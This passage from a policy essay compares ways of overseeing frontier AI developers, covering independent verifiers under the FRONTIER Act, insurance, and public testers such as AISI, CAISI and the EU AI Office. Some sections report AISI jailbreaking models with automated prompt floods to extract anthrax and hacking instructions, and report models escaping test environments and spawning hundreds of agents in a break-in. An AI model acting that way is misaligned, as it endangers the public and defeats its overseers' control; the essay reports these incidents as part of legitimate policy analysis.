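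The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. Google's plan leaves that question for later. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

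No test can show how much benefit justifies a given chance of mass death. Congress would set the standard in general terms, but a private firm would be the first to apply it to a real model. A narrower goal, like Hadfield's for biological weapons, would leave the verifier much less to decide. The government could still narrow the question by regulating how verifiers carry out assessments.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write those regulations and license the IVOs. The June draft of the bill gave the licensing to CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of an applicant's plan adequate, including its benchmarks and its methods for keeping them current, and would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank,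 praises the bill for using specialists' expertise while limiting Commerce to setting licensing criteria and stepping in when catastrophe is imminent. But judging whether a verifier's methods are adequate is much of what makes AI regulation hard. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary, who would otherwise need staff with skills like those of CAISI's testers.

Once licensed and hired, an IVO would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge the response. A developer that refuses access or fails to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, though the regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

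If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. These rules would at least supply the procedure that was missing in June 2026.

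| Scheme | Who must take part | Who sets the safety goal | What the private body decides | What government can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Developers the law covers | Government | The technical requirements, and whether a client meets them | Revoke a verifier's licence, penalise developers that have no verifier |
| Ball | Nobody | The private body | The standards, and whether a developer gets legal protection | Revoke a body's licence, which ends protection for all its clients |
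| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | Congress, in general terms | What to recommend, and whether to refer an emergency | Revoke a licence, order extra assessments, suspend a model in an emergency |

The bill makes the IVO an adviser and leaves formal authority with the government. The IVO could still gain authority in practice by reporting that all is well, since officials without their own testers would have little reason to look further. The Under Secretary could reduce this risk by reading the unredacted reports and ordering extra assessments to check earlier findings.

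### Independence and the size of the market

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing IVOs to the institutions that judge aircraft, drugs and company accounts. But public agencies approve aircraft and drugs, so IVOs are closer to financial auditors, the private firms that companies hire to give an opinion on their accounts.

The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific for audits than for IVOs. In the yearly audit of whether a developer follows its framework, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the detail to regulations, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding and to audit their own staff and leadership for independence from the AI industry. The bill tells the developer to "retain" an IVO but does not say who pays it.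 AI Frontiers considers it a key flaw that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, since a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

Strict independence has a drawback too, because it could exclude experts whom certifiers need. Ball expects that some of these experts would come from frontier developers and might still own shares in them. He suggests making them sell the shares, barring recent industry employees from a certifier's board, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

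IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But under this rule, a merely careless IVO would risk only its licence and reputation.

The more competitors an IVO has, the more seriously it will take the threat to its licence. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, says it focuses on a handful of companies. A verifier with two or three clients could hardly risk losing one, and a government might hesitate to close a verifier if it had only a few. Even Fathom, which supports the bill, concedes in *Independent Verification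 Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory certification. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews instead, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated that there would be few IVOs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. Developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take them on, so an Under Secretary could postpone the requirement indefinitely by licensing none.

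The bill's compute threshold is another weak point, because the Under Secretary could raise it above 10^26 but not lower it. A developer with one model above the threshold would fall under the bill, but its safety framework would only have to cover models above the threshold, which would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. As training methods improve, the bill might miss a leading company altogether, and only Congress could fix that.

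Among the developers, Anthropic most clearly supports compulsory audits. In June its chief executive called for models to be blocked until they had passed an audit, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. OpenAI wants CAISI to do the compulsory testing instead, and Google calls its proposed audits voluntary.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending in committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 other AI bills had cleared committee by then, but none had reached the House floor. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech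 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which the bill would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that a Republican White House leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

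### Enforcing the laws already on the books

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, argued in a 2023 New York Times essay that government already had much of the authority it needed. She wrote that AI tools are not exempt from existing rules, and that the FTC's powers already covered collusion, monopolisation and unfair competition in the AI industry. She also promised to pursue both scammers and the firms that supply them with AI tools.

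An agency that enforces general laws does not have to predict what a model will do. If a company makes a claim about its product, officials can ask what evidence it had. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and it did not need a laboratory to bring the case. Once it opens an investigation, the FTC can also demand internal documents, which narrows the information gap when officials know what to look for. AI companies have no special role in writing the standard, because the law applies to every business.

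This approach works much better for fraud and discrimination than for catastrophes. A developer might release a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon without making any false claim about it, and a penalty afterwards would not undo the deaths. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company no further reason to be careful once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from causing $1 trillion of damage than from causing $100 billion.

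Ball objects that the first real safety standards for AI would come from judges and juries with no expertise in it. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, which gives other companies little guidance, and victims receive only about half of the money awarded. Liability also usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. Ball argues that nearly any misuse of an AI model might count as foreseeable, since people use intelligence for almost everything. He compares developers to telephone companies, which victims of phone fraud cannot sue. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an AI model, unlike a telephone company, may supply the criminal's expertise.

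Ball and Khan disagree less than they seem to. Ball's proposed legal protection covers only tort claims and leaves consumer-protection and civil-rights law in force, so the FTC could still bring its cases.

### Making insurers pay for their mistakes

Mandatory insurance would give developers some of the incentives of liability before any harm occurs. AI Frontiers proposes legally requiring developers to carry liability insurance, instead of relying on verifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, while an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be immune from most claims. Insurers would therefore have good reason to inspect their clients, charge more to those with weak safeguards and refuse to cover the worst models.

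The regulator would have to decide how much cover to require and make sure that insurers can pay. It could do both without knowing how to test a model. The premium would reflect what the insurer's experts had learned, although an insurer competing for a large client might also cut its price.

Insurers, however, have the same information problem as regulators. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot see which models their clients use, how clients govern those models, or whether the safeguards clients claim exist, so they can't tell careful clients from careless ones. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their clients' security. CSIS focuses mainly on companies that use AI. Insuring frontier developers would be harder, because insurers would need to know about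 unreleased models and would have no record of past catastrophes on which to base prices.

Many insurers are avoiding the risk. Insurance Business reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced forms excluding AI in January 2026. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such deals are exceptions. If the law required insurance and nobody offered it, developers would have to stop work, and insurers, who hold no public authority, would in effect have stopped them. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty over tort liability left makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among many others, unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

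The worst losses may be too large to insure. An insurer's capital is limited, so every policy has a maximum payout, and the insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage above it. Insurers also rely on most clients not having accidents at the same time, but a single flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a major accident, and the law caps their total liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still keeps its own inspectors at the plants.

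Insurers may be better at creating demand for verifiers than at replacing them. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs a nonprofit that promotes safety audits, told Fortune (2026) that insurers, investors or large business customers could push developers to hire independent auditors. An insurer with money at stake would want an honest report, and might be better placed than the developer to choose the auditor. But the auditor would still need access to the developer's models and records, and an insurer can get that access only by refusing to cover companies that don't grant it.

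## Public bodies that test and supervise for themselves

Unlike an insurer, a government can compel a developer to hand over its records, and it can employ people who understand them. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as British prime minister, says that companies can't mark their own homework and that democratic institutions have to do it.

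There is a serious argument that public bodies have more authority when they employ their own testers. An agency with its own testers can check what a company tells it by repeating the company's tests and trying others the company did not think of, and it can refuse a release if the results are bad. Its testers also don't risk losing a client. If the testers and the decision-maker work for the same body, that body can act on a worrying result without waiting for an outside firm to refer it.

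The state can also handle secrets that a private body would struggle to protect. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body that tests frontier models will soon produce such information, and foreign spies will want it. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the US government. He and his co-authors propose that a small group of intelligence staff use their knowledge of real threats to improve the tests. They would divide the results into three tiers: public ratings, findings for the company alone, and classified details. They would still leave the testing itself to outside institutions such as RAND, so secrecy alone does not require government testers.

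Supporters add that a public body is accountable to voters, who can dismiss the government, and to legislators, who can question its officials. A private verifier answers mainly to its clients and to whoever licenses it.

### Three public testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has plenty of expertise but no legal power, so it cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a release. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That may be a good way to regulate a bank's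 chatbot, but it does not help with a model that only its developer uses.

AISI therefore depends on companies' goodwill, and for a long time it had plenty. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had seen Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, as a British official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying only a set of US organisations had access.

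The interruption was partial and short. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by October 12. But a foreign government had caused the interruption just by asking two companies, and AISI had no legal power to resist.

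CAISI is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It too tests models only with the developer's agreement.

Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has set the framework for such testing since June 2026. The Treasury and the security agencies develop a classified way to measure a model's cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before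 releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be "covered" just because it could help a novice build a biological weapon. The order does not mention CAISI. It only tells the security agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. CNA reports that CAISI plays some part in the testing framework, but the NSA has the power to decide which models are covered.

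The European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers but has had little hands-on experience of frontier models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, to which the office belongs, has been able to investigate the developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The office has 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget.

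The office can first demand documents from a company. If they are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the company's model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, which Better Regulation reproduces. Before asking for access, it may discuss the company's internal tests and safeguards in a "structured dialogue", as the European Commission's *Article 92* calls it. The Commission then adopts a decision that sets out how and by when the company must provide access. According to European Commission rules on evaluations, the decision can also specify how fast the model must respond, so a company could not comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

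A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Its members serve two-year terms and work on questions such as evaluation methods and which models pose systemic risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. If a simple majority agrees, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model, which gives the office grounds to investigate. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. But the panel is new, having first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

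| Body | Size | Legal powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | None | Voluntary |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | None | Voluntary, with up to 30 days for "covered" models under the executive order |
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, 38 of them in AI safety | Demand documents and access, order changes, impose fines, restrict or recall a model | Compulsory if the Commission orders it |

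### What government testers have found

AISI's red team poses as a malicious user and asks a model for something it should refuse to provide, such as the ingredients of a biological weapon. If the model refuses, a custom algorithm sends it thousands of prompts until one succeeds. The New York Times describes one test in which a chatbot eventually gave step-by-step instructions for making anthrax. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini.

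When AISI reports a gap, the developer tries to close it and reports back, which suggests that the developer either did not know about it or had not taken it seriously enough. But the finding proves only that experts with a special algorithm can defeat a safeguard. A novice may lack their skill and might also fail to carry out the model's instructions, so the finding does not settle whether the model gives novices "substantial help".

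One of AISI's cyber tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, AISI found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. AISI also estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, rather than almost threefold.

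Anthropic had already warned that Mythos was dangerous. AISI, which had no commercial interest in the model, confirmed the warning and compared Mythos with the other models it had tested. A developer cannot easily make that comparison itself, because it normally has no access to its rivals' unreleased models. AISI has also studied risks that go beyond any one product. In 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

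CAISI also used to publish assessments of models' capabilities and relative performance, but it stopped in June 2026, so outsiders can no longer judge how good its recent work is. The European Commission said in September that it was building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models. Until then, its access to models had depended on offers from companies. In May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to a cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

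### Knowledge by legal right

The AI Office began to use its new powers on August 24 by sending developers formal questions about their compliance with the AI Act, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some of the questions concerned how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on sale. The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

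Officials still lacked information after these answers, so on November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission did not know how many there had been in total or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. ECO reports that two OpenAI models had created more than 700 agents in the break-in at Hugging Face.

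A company with a duty to report can only tell officials what it knows. If it has not monitored its agents, officials can require it to start, but they first have to realise that the records are missing. They are more likely to notice if they follow the company closely than if they write to it after an incident.

Bank supervisors already do this. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Each team reads the bank's internal reports, some of which arrive daily, meets regularly with its managers, and occasionally examines one subject in depth. The team has the right to see almost any document and to question employees. It mostly assesses whether the bank manages its risks well, and checks the underlying data when an answer looks wrong or the question is especially important.

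A supervisor of AI companies could work in a similar way, reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, the alerts from a company's internal monitoring, and the evidence behind its safety claims. This would cover models that only employees use, which testing before release can miss. A company would also find it harder to prepare for questions it could not predict. Peter Wills, who argued for such a regime in a 2025 paper, would let the supervisor prohibit, delay, or reverse a model's deployment, or order changes to it.

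Finding enough people with the necessary skills would be harder than paying them. Between three and six American companies work at the frontier, so supervising them with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 45 to 120 people. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. At that rate, 120 supervisors would earn about $23 million a year. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, they would earn $120 million. Financial regulators commonly recover such costs through fees on the firms they supervise.

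Supervisors choose what to investigate and how hard to press, and they work largely in confidence because companies would otherwise share less. This way of working is supervision's main strength, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether supervisors are too lenient or too harsh. Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised.

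The supervisors could work mainly from their own offices, as British bank supervisors generally do, because much of the evidence is digital. They would not have to be stationed at the company, as nuclear inspectors are at American power plants. The main exception might be close examination of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Inspecting the weights on the company's premises is safer than giving the regulator a copy that someone could steal.

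Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants overseers inside AI companies at all times but thinks they should not be officials. At each company, a few people would join the internal chat, read the logs, question executives and be able to contact the government directly. He would recruit them from independent evaluators such as METR. He thinks that the US government lacks the talent to do the job, and that departments are fighting over AI policy, so expertise built in one could be wasted if another wins. He also thinks that having officials in a company's daily business would be too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in private firms.

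Leicht expects researchers to stop talking freely if an NSA team joins their chat. But they might also stop talking freely to an evaluator from a non-profit once that evaluator can call someone in government with the power to stop their project. His point about rival departments is stronger, because CAISI and the security agencies have competed for the same work. Even so, he accepts that the government would have to oversee the evaluators and would need some expertise of its own to do so.

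Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government reviews, which would probably need an act of Congress because Executive Order 14409 cannot serve as the basis for them. Companies could no longer refuse a review, but the mandate alone would not provide the reviewers. If CAISI had to examine every frontier model on its current budget, it would soon have to choose between delaying releases and approving models it had not tested properly.

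Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency with a much wider remit. It would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect personal data. They argue that the United States has for decades stretched old laws to cover new technologies, and that rules for a few frontier developers would be another stopgap. They say FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and a public agency that approves its work, and that AI has no equivalent of either.

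A broad agency could employ people who understand data, cloud computing and markets as well as models, and keep them when public attention moves on. But it would have to divide its time between catastrophic risk, privacy and competition, and Congress has struggled to pass even narrow AI bills. The agency's legal powers would matter as much as its staff. Anthropic has publicly asked for an agency that can block unsafe models, but Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a leaked draft of its bill set the bar for blocking a model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

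### Public computing and research

Governments can learn a lot about AI without any company's permission. UK Research and Innovation, which funds British science, has announced that it is committing £1.6 billion to AI over four years. AISI has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, and it publishes many of its testing tools for anyone to use. With public computers, scientists can run open-weight models, change them, remove their safeguards and repeat experiments as often as they like. They can also develop better ways to test models and train people whom a regulator will later want to hire. Some useful work needs very little money. For example, academics in Italy recently used poetry to get a model to give bomb-related instructions.

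None of this shows what an unreleased commercial model can do. A government could in principle train a powerful model of its own, but understanding that model would not establish whether a company's next one was safe. AISI has access to companies' models, but not to everything it needs. The institute describes its collaborations as giving it privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. As a result, they often cannot identify the cause of the faults they find.

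Public laboratories may also depend on the companies for their equipment. The British budget of October 2026 provided £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), which could exceed the public contribution. This arrangement is sensible for a laboratory that needs good models for its research, but it would be risky for a body that judges those same models, because a company could let it lapse after a critical report. To guard against this, Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that bind companies to provide money and access, including access to internal models.

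### Recruiting and keeping experts

AISI's top salary for ordinary staff is about a fifth of Thomas's benchmark, and some AI companies offer packages worth several million dollars. Many AISI staff turned such offers down. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, joined young from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

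These people accepted lower pay for work they considered important. AISI also attracts them with early access to models and the chance to influence a prime minister. Some in the institute call the work a "tour of duty", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the same phrase in July when he told Congress that CAISI needed more resources. Such tours bring in people with fresh knowledge, but when one ends, the agency may lose one of only two people who know how to run a test. Nguyen and colleagues would rather make evaluation a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterwards.

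ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. At Thomas's benchmark, the whole budget would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. The House science committee has unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the unit needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what CAISI would require. In October, Britain announced another £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its existing annual budget.

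CAISI has problems besides money. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, the first within days of his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official as saying that the second appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs. Other staff had left too. An engineer who might accept a fifth of the market salary for interesting work has less reason to accept it if the unit may soon lose that work to another agency.

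### Political control and its limits

In June 2026 White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. They also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing. Others in the administration thought the executive order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

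By November CAISI had still not resumed publication, although members of Congress had been asking about it since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, CNA had reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

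Some people welcome this because a unit close to the president may get more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone had. The claim that public testers answer to the public is weak in the American case, because CAISI now answers to the president's staff and voters cannot judge its work.

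AISI does better, though not perfectly. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Work on weapons and hacking requires some secrecy, but the institute can meet a committee of MPs without publishing dangerous details.

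A government that can test models well can also misuse its findings. It might delay a company that has annoyed the president, help a favoured rival, or exaggerate a danger so that its security agencies get a model first. Whether or not they were justified, the administration's sudden restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 made this a practical concern. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Better expertise would not solve this problem, since officials with excellent testers can still bargain in private, and their threats would be better informed.

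European law gives developers more protection. When the Commission demands information from a developer, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Any access to a model must be appropriate to the evaluation's aim. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the company can see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists these rights along with protection for confidential information and time limits on proceedings. These safeguards make arbitrary decisions harder but also slow the Commission down.

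The rules also cannot protect the Commission from pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". Officials who need access to American models, and whose governments trade with the United States, may hesitate to recall one.

Executive Order 14409 contains few comparable safeguards. It protects the confidentiality of what developers share, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a model early, which leaves room for favouritism. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory,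 assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the security agencies would still make the final decision.

This would provide a technical check on the NSA's judgement without handing the decision to a private body. It would take extra time and money, which the Federation considers manageable. The time may be harder to manage than the money, because a developer that has volunteered its model for up to 30 days can release it after that, even if the assessors haven't finished.

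## Where the law separates advice from delegated power

Research centres that assess the NSA's standards would only give advice. A private body that writes rules for AI companies and inspects them would do more than advise, so American courts would judge it under the private nondelegation doctrine. This doctrine limits how far government may hand its powers to private parties. The European Union has a similar rule, the Meroni doctrine. Courts developed both doctrines for the coal and steel industries.

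### Coal prices and telephone subsidies

In the 1930s Congress let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that the people setting the terms often had interests opposed to those of the companies bound by them. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The coal companies had the same expertise and self-interest under both laws, but under the second, the prices they proposed were not binding until the agency acted.

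The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms carriers a fee to subsidise phone and internet services. Each quarter a private non-profit company adds up the carriers' expected revenue and estimates what the subsidies will cost, and the FCC uses these figures to set the fee. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the company was in effect setting the fee.

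The Court disagreed. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review any of its actions afresh. The company may not make policy, and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. The FCC can also revise the company's figures before it sets the fee. Under this working test, a private body may make recommendations but must stay subordinate to an agency that makes the final decision. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted in a separate opinion that the doctrine should exist, according to the law firm Venable (2025), but no other justice joined her.

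### Who may investigate and punish

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private non-profit that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the FTC's supervision. At first the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this limited review made the Authority superior to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules, much as the SEC can with FINRA's.

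The same court ruled again in June 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) found that the amendment had made the rulemaking lawful, but that the enforcement was still unconstitutional. The Authority could open an investigation, demand records, search a stable and fine the owner without asking the FTC. The FTC could review the fine later, but there would be nothing to review if the owner settled, and it had no say over lawsuits the Authority brought to stop violations. Duncan compares this to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers. The enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law even if the police later reviewed the fines.

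The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld the same provisions. It considered the FTC's review of penalties sufficient and thought the FTC could adopt rules to restrain the Authority's investigators. Duncan answers that an agency can't use a rule to rewrite a division of powers that Congress enacted. His argument is strongest for searches, because no later review can undo one. Similarly, an inspector who has read how a frontier developer trains its models will still have that knowledge after any review. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent both cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*, but the two courts still disagree. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court again (*Off to the Races*, 2026).

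FINRA has done better in court. Duncan notes that the SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules and remove FINRA's board members for cause, while the FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing body. He leaves open whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional. The main test has been a lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA accused of violating an order more than 35,000 times and tried to expel in a fast-track proceeding. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) calls the ruling narrow but warns that it gives future challengers a theory to use.

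FINRA changed its rules to comply. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that a federal judge has since dismissed Alpine's whole complaint, finding that FINRA is a private body and subordinate to the SEC "at every turn".

### What the test demands of an AI body

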